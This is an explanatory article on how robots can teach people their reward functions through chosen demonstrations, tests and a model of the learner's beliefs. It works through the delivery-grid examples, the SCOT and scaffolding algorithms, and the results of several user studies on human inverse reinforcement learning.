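# Teaching people a robot's reward with tests, feedback and a running model of what they believe

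## What does it mean for a robot to teach a person its reward?

A reward function assigns a number to each thing a robot can do, and a robot that uses one picks the course of action with the highest total. People around the robot can see what it does, such as turning left when they expected it to go straight, but they can't see these numbers. Teaching a person the reward means giving them enough evidence, usually examples of the robot's behavior, to predict what it will do in situations where nobody has watched it yet.

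The problem belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research that tries to help people understand the behavior of systems trained to make decisions. Much of the work on teaching that adapts to the learner comes from Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons at Carnegie Mellon University. Their 2022 paper, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes two kinds of learner who would not get much help from a recording of one good run: an engineer who must certify a delivery robot for difficult terrain, and a new owner of a robot vacuum who wonders how much clutter will make it avoid an area.

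### The delivery robot

The group's standing example is a robot on a small grid that has to bring a package to a destination. Some cells hold mud, some are walls, and there may be a station where the robot can recharge. Its reward counts three things, or reward features: crossing mud, recharging, and taking an action. A reward weight says how much each feature adds or subtracts. In Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, the weights are proportional to (−3, 3.5, −1), so that

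reward of a path = −3 × (mud cells crossed) + 3.5 × (recharges) − 1 × (actions taken).

A four-action route through one mud cell earns −7, while a six-action route without mud earns −6, so the robot walks around the mud. A recharge adds 3.5, so it is worth two extra actions but not four. In the user studies, the mud penalty applies when the robot leaves the cell, which makes no difference for a path that passes through.

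### Why the reward and not the moves

A person could memorize the best path for one layout, but that path may be wrong if the mud moves by one cell. In his doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) counts 25,600 possible demonstrations in one version of the delivery grid. They come from moving the robot, its cargo, the mud and the station, but three weights generate them all.

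A Markov decision process formally describes an environment by its states, the available actions, how each action changes the state, the starting state, the reward, and a factor that discounts later rewards (set to one in the calculations here). A domain is a family of environments that share the actions, the discount and the reward but differ in layout. A policy assigns an action to every state of an environment, and an optimal policy collects the most reward there. A demonstration is one path that follows an optimal policy from a given start. Each layout has its own optimal policy, so a person who must handle new layouts needs to know the reward that those policies are derived from. Lee cites Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who in 2000 called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of a task".

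Lee and colleagues chose to show people the robot's behavior and let them infer the weights. Reading out the three weights would be quicker, but the researchers suspected that people would struggle to work out behavior from numbers, especially when there are many features or when a feature is vague, such as a driver's aggressiveness.

### Inferring a reward, and choosing examples for someone who infers

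Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring from behavior a reward that would explain it. It began as a problem for machines, but cognitive scientists have found that it also describes fairly well how people understand one another. We assume that others are pursuing something without giving up too much for it, and we infer what they must value for their behavior to make sense. The Carnegie Mellon work models the learner this way. The person watches demonstrations, infers the reward weights, and plans with them to predict the robot's path in a new layout.

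In machine teaching, a teacher uses a model of the learner to choose suitable examples. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a learner locating a cut-off between 0 and 1, where items below it are negative and items above it are positive. To place the cut-off to within 0.001, a learner who receives random labeled items needs roughly a thousand. A learner who can choose which items to ask about needs around ten, because each answer halves the interval. A teacher who already knows the cut-off can teach it with two, one just below and one just above.

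Teaching with so few examples depends on knowing how the learner learns. In another of their examples, the teacher wants to convey the slope of a line through the origin. One point on the line is enough for a learner who fits by ordinary least squares. A learner whose method shrinks every estimate toward zero will get the wrong slope from that point, so the teacher has to move the point off the line to compensate. A robot that misjudges how a person reasons can make the same mistake and choose demonstrations suited to a different learner.

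For robots, Lee adopts a formulation by Isaac Lage and colleagues in which the robot selects a fixed number of demonstrations from all those possible, so that the policy the learner reconstructs is as close as possible to the robot's own. Since the learner is supposed to reconstruct the policy from the weights, teaching the policy means conveying the weights.

### What the learner knows at the start

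The learner knows everything about the environment except the weights, including the layout, the available actions, their effects, and which features the reward counts. In the 2024 study, the researchers told participants the features in advance but drew the objects as plain colored shapes, so that nobody could rely on everyday ideas about mud and batteries. They also assumed the learner starts with one belief, that actions reduce the reward, because people expect a robot to take the shortest path.

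The calculations below depend on some further assumptions, which are generous to the learner. The learner must take each demonstration to be the best path available, since someone who thinks the robot blundered into the mud will conclude nothing about the penalty for mud. The learner must also be able to plan. And the reward must break down into a few features that a person can name, which for now rules out most rewards that a neural network represents internally. Lee concedes that real learners sometimes seem to copy what they saw without inferring any reward, and sometimes plan badly even when they can see the weights.

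The weights (−3, 3.5, −1) and (−6, 7, −2) rank every pair of paths in the same order, so no demonstration can show which one the robot has. Setting every weight to zero is worse, because all paths are then equally good and any behavior fits. Lee and colleagues avoid both problems by requiring the weight vector to have length one. Dividing the first vector by its length, √(9 + 12.25 + 1) ≈ 4.72, gives roughly (−0.64, 0.74, −0.21). Only the ratios between weights matter, so the smallest possible lesson compares two features, for example by showing how many actions a mud cell is worth.

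### Two demonstrations about mud

Suppose the learner compares the robot's path with some alternative. Write μ for the list of feature counts along a path (mud cells, recharges, actions) and w for the weights. If the robot's path is optimal, it earns at least as much as the alternative:

w · (μ_robot − μ_alternative) ≥ 0.

An inequality of this kind is a constraint on the weights. The alternative that the learner would have expected is a counterfactual.

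In the first demonstration, one mud cell lies on the direct route and the robot takes two extra actions to go around it. If the direct route has n actions, the robot's counts are (0, 0, n + 2) and those of the direct route are (1, 0, n). The difference is (−1, 0, 2), and the constraint reads −w_mud + 2 w_action ≥ 0, or

w_mud ≤ 2 w_action.

Both weights are negative, so this means that a mud cell costs at least as much as two actions.

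The learner now has reason to think mud is costly and no idea where the cost stops. Confronted with a layout where avoiding the mud takes four extra actions, many people would expect the robot to make the longer detour too. It goes straight through. Its counts are (1, 0, n), those of the detour are (0, 0, n + 4), and the difference is (1, 0, −4). Hence w_mud − 4 w_action ≥ 0, or

w_mud ≥ 4 w_action.

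Together, the two demonstrations show that the penalty for a mud cell is between two and four times the penalty for an action. These limits lie on either side of the true value of three, much as the two items in the cut-off example lie on either side of the cut-off.

The published illustration of the second case shows two mud patches, but the direct path can cross only one of them. Crossing both would cost six, against four for the detour, so a robot with these weights would have gone around. Presumably the second patch lies beside the first, where it lengthens the detour without adding to the cost of the direct path. That fits Lee's description in AIhub's *Interview with Mike Lee* (2024), where the robot crosses a long patch of mud along its shorter axis. In the text of the 2024 paper, the second demonstration sets an upper bound on the cost of mud, but in a caption it sets a lower bound.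 The caption is right only about the weight, which is negative, so a lower bound on the weight is an upper bound on the cost.

A third demonstration could narrow the range further, but only with more than one mud cell. On a grid where the robot moves up, down, left and right, any two routes between the same cells differ by an even number of moves, so a single mud cell can't give tighter bounds than two and four. If the robot had to choose between crossing three mud cells in a row and taking a detour that adds eight actions, it would take the detour, because the total mud penalty is equivalent to nine actions. The learner could then conclude that the penalty for each mud cell is at least 2.67 actions. A delivery grid of ten squares, the size in the 2024 study, has no room for this demonstration.

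Anyone who puts the penalty for mud strictly between two and four actions will correctly predict every choice between one mud cell and a detour. But a more precise estimate can matter when the robot can also recharge. Suppose two routes are equally long, but one is clean and the other crosses a mud cell and reaches the station. The robot takes the second because recharging is worth 3.5 actions and the mud penalty is only 3. A learner who has the value of recharging right but believes the mud penalty is 3.8 will predict the first.

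Lee and colleagues treat each constraint as a knowledge component, a term from education research for a concept, principle, fact or skill that a teacher can infer from a student's performance on related tasks. "Mud costs at least two actions" is one component and "mud costs at most four" is another, so a teacher can test them separately. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) also uses the term. In its example of a robot vacuum, one component might be the trade-off between a longer path and the distance the robot keeps from furniture.

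### How much a demonstration leaves open

The behavior equivalence class (BEC) of a demonstration is the set of all weights under which that demonstration is optimal. Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum used it to choose demonstrations for machines that learn by IRL, and it remains a standard tool. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) extends it from demonstrations to other kinds of feedback and measures the ambiguity of a reward by the volume of the region of weights that remains.

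With three features and weights of length one, every candidate reward is a point on the surface of a sphere. Each constraint cuts the sphere in half through its center and rules out one side. The BEC is the region of the surface left after all the cuts, and its area measures the learner's remaining uncertainty. In the mud lesson, a learner who believes only that each action lowers the reward starts with half the sphere. The first demonstration leaves a slice of about 7.4 percent of the whole surface, and the second cuts that to about 3.5 percent. The slice is narrow but runs from pole to pole, like a segment of an orange, because neither layout contained a recharging station. As far as the learner can tell, the weight on recharging could be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive.

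These areas apply to a learner who performs IRL without error. Lee therefore distinguishes a demonstration's information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty, from its informativeness, the reduction that actually occurs in a person's head. Information gain is a geometric quantity, while informativeness depends on whether the person thinks of the relevant alternative and on what they believed beforehand. Someone who already expected the robot to go straight through the mud learns nothing from watching it do so, whatever the area of the BEC.

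### Scoring a prediction

Nobody can read a person's weights directly, so the researchers show the learner a new layout and ask them to trace the path they predict the robot will take. They score the answer by its regret, which is the reward of the optimal path minus the reward of the traced path. Regret is zero for a perfect answer and larger for more serious mistakes.

With the weights scaled to length one, a learner who sends the robot through a mud cell that it could have avoided without losing points elsewhere has a regret of 3/4.72, or 0.64. A learner who predicts the four-action detour when the robot goes straight through has a regret of only 1/4.72, or 0.21, because the two routes differ by a single point. Counting right and wrong answers would treat these mistakes alike, though the first learner has missed that mud lowers the reward and the second has overestimated by how much.

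Lee considered dividing regret by the reward of the optimal path but decided against it. In his illustration, the same needless mud cell scores 0.60 on a short trip and 0.43 on a longer one, although the learner has misunderstood the same thing both times. He grants that division would be fairer when comparing domains whose rewards differ greatly in size. However regret is scaled, a regret of zero on one test shows only that the learner's weights, if the learner is using weights at all, lie somewhere in the BEC of that path. For a layout with neither mud nor a station, the BEC is the entire half of the sphere on which actions have negative reward.

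### Fixed curriculum and closed loop

A fixed curriculum is a series of demonstrations that the robot selects before the first lesson, assuming that the learner will draw the intended conclusion from each. It doesn't change if the learner draws a different one. A closed loop adds tests and acts on the answers. If the learner predicts a four-action detour after seeing the robot walk straight through the mud, the robot has evidence that the learner missed the upper bound on the penalty for mud. It can correct the answer, revise its estimate of what the learner believes (the 2024 system keeps this estimate as a set of weighted guesses, called a particle filter), and choose another demonstration or test for that bound before moving on to recharging. Zhu and colleagues call the general method probing. The teacher gives a few examples, asks the student to predict a new case, and uses the reply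 to update its assumptions about the student. A closed loop can help when a learner departs from the robot's model, but a fixed curriculum takes less work to run and can be just as good for a learner who follows as expected.

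## How well do demonstration sets chosen in advance work?

The shortest useful fixed curriculum would contain just enough demonstrations to narrow the weights as far as the robot's behavior allows. In 2012, Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes published an algorithm for finding one. It scatters random points over the space of possible weights and keeps adding the demonstration that rules out the most points. Brown and Niekum (2018) found in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this algorithm tends to stop too early. Random points give a poor estimate of the remaining region's volume when there are many features. Also, if the robot demonstrates two equally good actions from the same state, the constraints leave a region with no volume, so the algorithm stops even if the learner still knows little about the other weights.

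### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum's replacement, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), doesn't measure volumes. It treats the constraints as a checklist:

1. Compute the robot's optimal policy. In each state, compare the best action with every other action, assuming optimal behavior afterwards. Each comparison gives one constraint on the weights.
2. Use linear programming to discard every constraint that follows from the others.
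3. Generate demonstrations from all the possible starting states and note which of the remaining constraints each one conveys.
4. Pick the demonstration that covers the most constraints not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

Suppose the delivery layouts gave six constraints: an action costs something, a mud cell costs at least two actions, it costs at most four, a recharge is worth at least two actions, it is worth at most four, and it is worth at least as much as a mud cell costs. Three of them are enough. If mud costs at least two actions, a recharge is worth at least as much as mud costs, and a recharge is worth at most four actions, then the other three follow. (Mud can't cost more than four actions, for example, because it costs no more than a recharge.)

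Suppose that in one layout the robot takes two extra actions to avoid a mud cell and ignores a station that would take four extra actions to visit. This demonstration covers two of the three constraints, so SCOT picks it first. In a second demonstration, the robot crosses mud to reach a station although a clean route of the same length is open, and this covers the third constraint.

Greedy picking doesn't always find the smallest possible set. Brown and Niekum prove that it has an approximation factor of 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, for three common kinds of IRL algorithm if the demonstrations contain no errors. For greedy covering, such a factor normally means that a set of any size covers at least 63 percent of what the best set of that size could cover.

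Both algorithms were tested on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, where each demonstration was a single action in a single state. SCOT took about a second and chose an average of 17.2 demonstrations. An IRL algorithm that learned from them picked a wrong action in 0.7 percent of states. The older algorithm, with ten million random points, took almost three hours and chose an average of 8.5 demonstrations, from which the learner picked a wrong action in 18.6 percent of states.

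All these learners were algorithms, and SCOT suits them well. An ideal IRL learner extracts every constraint from every demonstration, remembers them all and combines them without error. The order of the demonstrations doesn't affect what it learns, and a second example of the same trade-off teaches it nothing new.

### Learners who infer approximately

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, doubted that people infer so exactly. Someone watching a self-driving car may not be able to tell the best path for one set of weights from a path that is very slightly worse. Their method therefore starts with a set of candidate weight vectors, all equally probable, and estimates how each example would shift a person's belief among them:

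P(w | paths seen) ∝ P(w) × P(path 1 | w) × P(path 2 | w) × …

The robot adds whichever example most raises the probability of its true weights, up to ten examples. For an exact learner, P(path | w) is one if the path is optimal under w and zero otherwise, so a single path that is not optimal under a candidate eliminates it permanently. Huang and colleagues relaxed this rule in two ways. One learner keeps a candidate as long as the candidate's best path is close enough to the path shown. The other never eliminates a candidate but gives it less weight the further apart the two paths are. They measured distance by the difference in reward, the physical gap between the paths, or whether both paths followed the same broad strategy.

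The examples came from a simulated car on a three-lane highway with one other car, in 21,216 configurations. The car's reward had five features, including its distance from the other car and its acceleration. Depending on the situation, the car might merge ahead of the other car or behind it, follow a slow car or pass it, and change lanes or speed up to get away from a tailgater. The exact model produced a set of only one example, because every other candidate reward would have made the car drive at least slightly differently in that situation.

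The researchers recruited 191 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each participant watched the examples chosen under one model, then predicted which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which was scored as positive if they were right and negative if they were wrong.

Most of the approximate models did little better than the exact one. The best of them, which used physical distance and eliminated candidates outright, beat it (p = .025). But Huang and colleagues picked this model because it had scored highest, then compared it with the exact model using the same participants, which tends to overstate the best model's advantage.

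In a follow-up, 28 people watched eight examples from randomly selected situations, as if they had happened to be nearby while the car was driving. The best model also did better than these random examples, but the difference was not significant (p = .23). The exact model's single example seemed to do worse than the random ones.

The researchers looked at which test questions people got wrong and found that it mattered a great deal whether the examples covered every strategy. Participants who had only seen the car merge ahead of another car, never behind one, tended to think it would always merge ahead. They did worse on questions about merging behind than people who had seen neither strategy. Scores correlated strongly with the number of helpful examples, with one-sided exposure counted as negative (r = 0.83).

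One possible reason is that people also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Brown and Niekum built an IRL algorithm that does this too. It favors rewards for which a teacher would sensibly have chosen the given examples, and it learned faster than a standard algorithm when a teacher had chosen them.

Huang and colleagues then added examples until every strategy had appeared at least once and tested 53 more people. The best model with full coverage beat the random examples (p = .049), while random examples with full coverage did not (p = .159). The researchers acknowledge not correcting for multiple comparisons, and even a small correction would raise .049 above .05. They also report a marginal overall benefit of coverage, F(1,107) = 1.82 with p = .07, but an F of that size gives a p-value of about .18. The reported p-value would fit if 1.82 were a t statistic.

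In the journal version, *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives* (2019), Huang, Held and colleagues concluded that their candidate models don't fully capture how people extrapolate from a robot's behavior. Lee also objects to the fixed set of candidate weights. The set has to include the true weights, and because the method never replaces unlikely candidates with ones from a more promising region, a poor initial sample can slow the teaching.

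### Easy demonstrations first

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept SCOT and added techniques that human teachers use. They suspected that the smaller a demonstration's BEC area, the harder it is for a person to work out what it reveals about the weights. They therefore tried scaffolding, ordering instruction so that information and difficulty rise gradually.

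Their algorithm first reserves places for SCOT's demonstrations. To fill the rest of the teaching budget, it sorts all possible demonstrations by BEC area, groups them into six clusters and draws candidates from every second cluster, so that neighboring demonstrations differ clearly in how much they reveal. It then reverses the list, so the learner sees the demonstrations with the largest areas first and SCOT's last. SCOT's demonstrations come last even if one has a large area, because showing it early could make the later ones redundant.

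Among the candidate layouts, the algorithm prefers one that closely resembles its neighbor in the sequence. If two layouts differ only by one extra mud patch, the learner has a good chance of seeing why the robot changed its route. Among the closest matches, the algorithm picks the visually simplest. In the delivery domain, this is the layout with the fewest mud patches, because mud that the robot would never have touched can only distract the learner.

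Lee and colleagues also used the BEC area to rate the difficulty of test questions. The larger a path's area, the more reward weights lead to it, and the easier it is to predict with only a rough idea of the reward.

Two online studies with 162 people used three grid domains. In this version of the delivery domain, there was no recharging station. The robot earned 26 for delivering the package, with the usual penalties of 3 for each mud cell and 1 for each action. It could also exit immediately, and did so when the trip wasn't worth making. For example, a delivery with 20 actions and three mud cells would incur penalties of 29, more than the 26 it earned. In the two-goal domain, two destinations had different rewards. In the skateboard domain, each action had a smaller penalty after the robot picked up a skateboard.

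After a tutorial, participants watched videos of the robot in each domain and then traced the path they thought was best in six new layouts. Two layouts were easy, two medium and two hard, as graded by BEC area. Only a path with the maximum reward counted as correct.

The difficulty grading worked well. Across both studies, the share of correct answers was 0.89 on easy tests, 0.68 on medium ones and 0.36 on hard ones, and people were less confident on the harder tests. However, the researchers had filtered the tests by hand, partly because BEC area is a poor measure of difficulty when the robot exits. A demonstration that ends in an exit often rules out only half the sphere, so by this measure it should be easy to predict. In pilots, people found exits hard to predict, perhaps because they looked for the best way to complete the task and didn't ask whether it was worth completing. BEC area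 also can't show that a test is hard for a beginner but easy for someone who has already learned the weights.

### Did the chosen sets help?

In the first study, 54 people saw low-information, medium-information or SCOT demonstrations. Every group saw as many as SCOT needed, which was two each for delivery and skateboard and three for two-goal. The SCOT group got 61% of the tests right, compared with 65% for medium information and 67% for low. These differences are well within chance (p = .30), and with 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. But there was no sign that the theoretically best sets taught more, even on the hard tests. Participants also rated demonstrations with more information as less informative.

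The second study gave 108 people five demonstrations per domain. One group saw them in the scaffolded order, from easy to hard, and another saw the same ones in reverse. A third group saw only high-information demonstrations, a condition that Lee and colleagues call "no scaffolding". In each group, half the participants saw layouts chosen for similarity and simplicity, and half saw layouts chosen for dissimilarity and complexity.

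Overall, scaffolding made no significant difference (p = .98). On hard tests, the group without scaffolding did better than the easy-to-hard group, by 0.46 to 0.34 (p = .05). On easy and medium tests it did slightly worse, though not significantly. The gap on hard tests may not come from the order, because the two groups also saw different demonstrations, and the group without scaffolding had more practice with the kind of decision in those tests. Only the comparison between the easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy groups isolates the order, and their results were almost identical.

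The choice of visuals had a clearer effect on hard tests. People who had seen similar and simple layouts got 45% right, against 31% for those who had seen cluttered and dissimilar ones (p < .001). There was no significant difference on easy and medium tests. When Lee later separated the domains, only the skateboard domain showed significant effects on hard tests. People there got 62% right with similar, simple visuals and 33% with cluttered, dissimilar ones. They also did better without scaffolding (61%) than with it (39%). Because the benefit of the visuals was found mainly in this one small grid world, it may not carry over to other tasks.

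Participants who saw the better visuals also reported more mental effort and more puzzlement. Lee and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the layouts were so similar and nobody could rewatch an earlier video. One participant wondered why the robot had exited in one layout and finished the task in the next "even though it was the same". The two layouts did differ, but so slightly that someone relying on memory could miss it. In later studies, the group let people go back to earlier demonstrations.

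### Were two or three demonstrations too few?

An ideal IRL learner who saw SCOT's demonstrations and planned without error would have answered every test correctly, but the people who saw them missed about four in ten. In the second study, the five demonstrations should also have conveyed everything there was to know, yet no group got more than half of the hard tests right. The studies scored only the final path, so some of these errors may come from poor planning. But the exact model clearly fails to describe the whole process, from watching the robot to predicting its behavior.

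Lee and colleagues suggest that two or three demonstrations were too few, because people may need to see the same trade-off more than once. That seems reasonable, but the second study gives it little support. Its participants saw about twice as many demonstrations, yet going by the published averages, people in both studies got about 64% of all tests right. On hard tests, they got roughly 32% right in the first study and 38% in the second. The comparison is loose because the sets also differed in content, and five demonstrations may still be too few. Huang and colleagues found no relationship between the number of examples and people's scores (r = 0.03), which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the number.

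BEC area predicted the difficulty of a test well but was a poor guide to what a demonstration would teach. A likely reason is that a test with a large area is easier to get right however the person arrives at an answer, while a demonstration with a small area helps only if the learner compares the robot's path with the right alternatives. SCOT uses alternatives that deviate from the robot's path by one action and then follow the optimal policy. People are more likely to imagine a completely different route, which is why the group's next algorithm predicts the learner's counterfactuals. Lee and colleagues also suspect that people settle for approximate inference. If some learners were copying, that would explain why people did better on hard tests after watching hard demonstrations.

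The 2021 algorithm also calculates BEC area as if the learner knew nothing beforehand, so it rates a second showing of the same demonstration as highly as the first.

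## How are lessons ordered so that features come in one at a time?

In 2022, Lee and colleagues built an algorithm that takes the learner's existing beliefs into account. It predicts which path the learner would expect in each layout and picks a layout where the robot takes a different one. They call this counterfactual scaffolding. They combined it with feature scaffolding, which limits the early demonstrations to two features so that a person can weigh mud against actions before recharging is introduced.

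### Predicting what the learner expects

The group's 2021 method, like SCOT, relied on one-action deviations from the robot's path. Lee and colleagues think this may credit people with conclusions they never drew, because people don't check every possible action at every step. It may also miss the comparison people do make. For example, when the robot goes straight through the mud, many people will have expected it to take the whole detour. But one of the one-action deviations avoids the mud at first and crosses it later, which no set of weights would lead the robot to do.

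In the new algorithm, every alternative is the best path under some weights that the learner might believe in. Comparing it with the robot's path gives a constraint on the weights, as before. The algorithm builds the curriculum before teaching starts:

1. Begin with the region of weights that the learner might hold. In the user study, this was the half of the sphere on which actions lower the reward.
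2. Draw a sample of weight vectors from the region.
3. For every possible demonstration, work out which path each sampled vector would lead the learner to expect, and turn each comparison with the robot's path into a constraint.
4. Apply all these constraints to the region and measure the area that remains.
5. Add the demonstration with the largest ratio of old area to new area, shrink the region accordingly, and return to step 2. Stop when no demonstration has a ratio above one.

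The 2022 pseudocode runs until the ratio reaches zero, which can't happen. Lee corrected the stopping value to one in his dissertation.

Step 4 still overestimates how much the learner infers from a demonstration. It pools the constraints from all the sampled beliefs, although a real person probably has only one or two expectations about where the robot will go. If the robot crosses mud to save four actions, someone who thinks mud is as bad as ten actions would be surprised. Someone who thinks it is only as bad as three would expect the crossing, and may not notice that it sets an upper limit on the penalty for mud. The algorithm assumes that both people now know the limit.

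### Different enough, but not too different

Lee (2024), in *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations*, explains the aim with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of tasks that a student can't yet manage alone but can manage with the right help. Learners learn little if the robot does almost exactly what they expected, but if its behavior is too far from what they expected, they may not be able to make sense of it in one step. Teachers can also apply the idea to exercises. According to Lee, the language app Duolingo looks for questions that a user has an 81 percent chance of answering correctly.

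The 2022 algorithm covers only half of this idea, because it picks the demonstration that departs most from the learner's expectations, with no upper limit. It would choose a layout showing both that mud costs at least two actions and that it costs at most four over a layout showing only one of these. Lee and colleagues added a limit in 2024, with a curriculum that conveys one new constraint per demonstration wherever possible.

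In 2022, feature scaffolding was the only thing that slowed the pace of the lessons. To hide a feature, the algorithm removes every demonstration that would produce a constraint involving its weight. At least two features must stay visible, because behavior reveals only the ratios between weights. The algorithm counts how often each feature appears in the constraints from all possible demonstrations and hides the rarest first. Common features are useful for comparison with the others, and the most common is taking an action. With one feature hidden, the algorithm selects demonstrations until none of those left would add information. Then it hides a different feature and repeats these steps. At the end it hides nothing, so the learner can see trade-offs among all three features.

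### The delivery curriculum in numbers

In the delivery domain, the first lessons cover mud and actions, the next cover recharging and actions, and the last cover all three together. The table is for a learner who infers without error and starts knowing only that actions lower the reward.

| What the robot does | What the learner can conclude | Share of the sphere left |
|---|---|---|
| (before any demonstration) | Actions lower the reward | 50% |
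| Takes two extra actions to avoid a mud cell | Mud costs at least two actions | 7.4% |
| Crosses a mud cell to save four actions | Mud costs at most four actions | 3.5% |
| Takes two extra actions to recharge | A recharge is worth at least two actions | 0.76% |
| Passes up a recharge four actions away | A recharge is worth at most four actions | 0.42% |
| Crosses a mud cell to recharge, on a route of equal length | A recharge is worth at least as much as a mud cell costs | 0.21% |

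The calculations for recharging work like those for mud. A recharge earns 3.5 points and each extra action loses one, so the robot should make a detour to recharge only if it adds at most three actions. Detours on this grid always add an even number of actions, so the learner can only see those of two, which gain 1.5 points, and four, which lose 0.5. When the robot takes the two-action detour, its counts of mud, recharges and actions are (0, 1, n + 2), against (0, 0, n) for the direct route. The difference is (0, 1, 2), which gives the constraint w_recharge + 2 w_action ≥ 0. When the robot passes up the four-action detour, the difference is (0, −1, −4), which gives w_recharge + 4 w_action ≤ 0.

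Suppose all three features affect the reward and the robot can reach the station only by crossing one mud cell. If this route is no longer than the clean one, the robot gains 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 by taking it. If it is longer, the robot needs at least two extra actions, because the grid again rules out a single one. With two, the gain becomes a loss of 1.5 (0.5 − 2 = −1.5).

Showing the robot refusing that last trade would teach nothing new to a learner who has seen the first four demonstrations. That learner already knows that a recharge is worth at most four actions and that the penalty for mud is at least that of two actions. The combined penalty for crossing the mud and taking two extra actions must therefore be at least as large as the value of the recharge. The area ratio is exactly one, so the algorithm leaves the demonstration out. The same demonstration would teach something to a learner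 who knew nothing about mud or recharging.

The algorithm divides the areas rather than subtracting them because, as Lee noticed, differences in area undervalue a demonstration when the learner's belief is already narrow in one direction but still wide in another. The first mud demonstration removes 43 percent of the sphere and the first recharge demonstration less than 3 percent, although both teach something basic about a new feature. Their ratios are much closer, at 6.8 and 4.6.

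The amount learned from each constraint varies, however. The five ratios are 6.8, 2.1, 4.6, 1.8 and 2.0, so each new feature starts with a large ratio and continues with a smaller one. Any procedure that always picks the largest ratio will tend to produce this pattern. The 2021 method instead started with the demonstrations that revealed least.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* later used a fixed curriculum of this kind. Every participant saw the same demonstrations, chosen to address misconceptions learners are likely to share.

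### The cost of considering every layout

The algorithm has to consider every layout it might show, and each additional cell that may or may not hold mud doubles the number of layouts. Lee counted 25,600 possible demonstrations in one small delivery domain. With a sample of 25 beliefs, the number the group used in 2024, choosing a single demonstration would mean comparing 640,000 expected paths with the robot's. The 2024 system had to choose demonstrations while people waited, so Lee solved the planning problem in advance for 2,500 beliefs.

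Adding features makes the problem worse, because k features allow 2^k − k − 1 ways to leave at least two of them visible, which is 4 for three features and 1,013 for ten. Lee acknowledges this exponential growth and leaves a more efficient version of the method to future work. He also notes that people struggle to reason about statistical relationships among more than three variables at once, and he suggests grouping related features into a few broader ones and teaching those.

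Nobody could list all the environments in a continuous or real-world setting, so Lee proposes starting from the constraint the learner needs and searching for an environment that would reveal it. He compares this to goal recognition design, in which researchers look for an environment that forces an agent to show its goal as early as possible.

### How hard is a test for this learner?

The 2021 studies graded a test by the BEC area of its correct path, which is the same for every learner. Lee and colleagues instead used the overlap between the weights that produce the correct path and the weights the learner might hold. A smaller overlap means a harder test. To find the weights that produce the correct path, they combined the constraints from one-action deviations with the constraints from the learner's likely expectations, because either set alone can miss an alternative.

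In one test, avoiding a mud cell would require four extra actions. The correct answer is to go straight through, and any learner who thinks the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for four actions will give it. For someone who knows only whether each feature raises or lowers the reward, 84 percent of the possible weights lead to the correct answer. After a demonstration in which the robot takes two extra actions to avoid mud, the figure drops to 47 percent. The test becomes harder because the learner has correctly ruled out the smallest penalties for mud. Once the learner has also seen the robot cross mud to avoid four extra actions, all the remaining weights lead to the correct answer.

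The example also shows that the measure is ambiguous. The pseudocode divides one by the overlap but does not specify whether the overlap is an area or a share of the learner's beliefs. If it is an area, it is the same before and after the second demonstration, even though the test has gone from hard to trivial. Lee's dissertation abstract describes it as a proportion, which solves the problem. Either version ranks several tests for one learner in the same order.

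### The 2022 study

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people on the platform Prolific, assigned 54 to each of four groups and removed four outliers. Half the participants saw demonstrations selected by counterfactual scaffolding, and the other half saw a baseline selection made with the 2021 method. Within each half, only one group had feature scaffolding.

Every participant learned about three domains, with five demonstrations each in delivery and tiles and seven in skateboard. In tiles, two kinds of tile carry different penalties. In skateboard, an action carries a smaller penalty if the robot is riding a skateboard or following a marked path. (Lee's dissertation gives the path a weight of −5.25, which doesn't fit this description and may be a copying error, since one of the tiles has the same weight.) The researchers told participants which features mattered, disguised the objects as abstract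 shapes, and let people rewatch demonstrations before the tests. In theory, the demonstrations narrowed down the weights equally in all four groups.

In each domain, participants then traced the robot's path in six new layouts, two easy, two medium and two hard. Only an optimal path counted as correct. People got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones (p < .001), and they were less confident on harder tests. The new measure ranked the tests well, though the spread was about the same as with the cruder measure in 2021. The researchers rated the tests' difficulty for one imaginary learner, who knew only whether each weight was positive or negative, so the study didn't show whether adjusting the ratings to each participant's beliefs would predict their results better.

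Counterfactual scaffolding made no significant difference to the overall score (p = .49). On easy tests, people who had it scored 83%, against 90% for those with the baseline selection (p = .002). On hard tests they scored higher, 44% against 37%, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = .048). They also reported more mental effort, rewatched demonstrations slightly more often and took longer over each test. The published times of 2.95 and 2.49 seconds look too short for tracing a path and rating one's confidence, so the unit may be wrong.

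Feature scaffolding had no detectable effect on scores (p = .18), mental effort or how informative people found the demonstrations. Lee and colleagues suggest that with only three features, there was too little complexity to reduce. But the scores of the separate groups complicate this null result:

| Selection | Feature scaffolding | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |
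| Counterfactual | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Baseline | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Baseline | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |

The whole loss on easy tests comes from the group that had counterfactual selection without feature scaffolding, which scored significantly lower on these tests than each of the other three groups. Introducing features gradually seems to have prevented this loss when the algorithm picked the most surprising demonstrations, but it had little effect with the baseline selection. Averaging results across the two selection methods hides this contrast. The differences in overall scores were not significant (p = .12).

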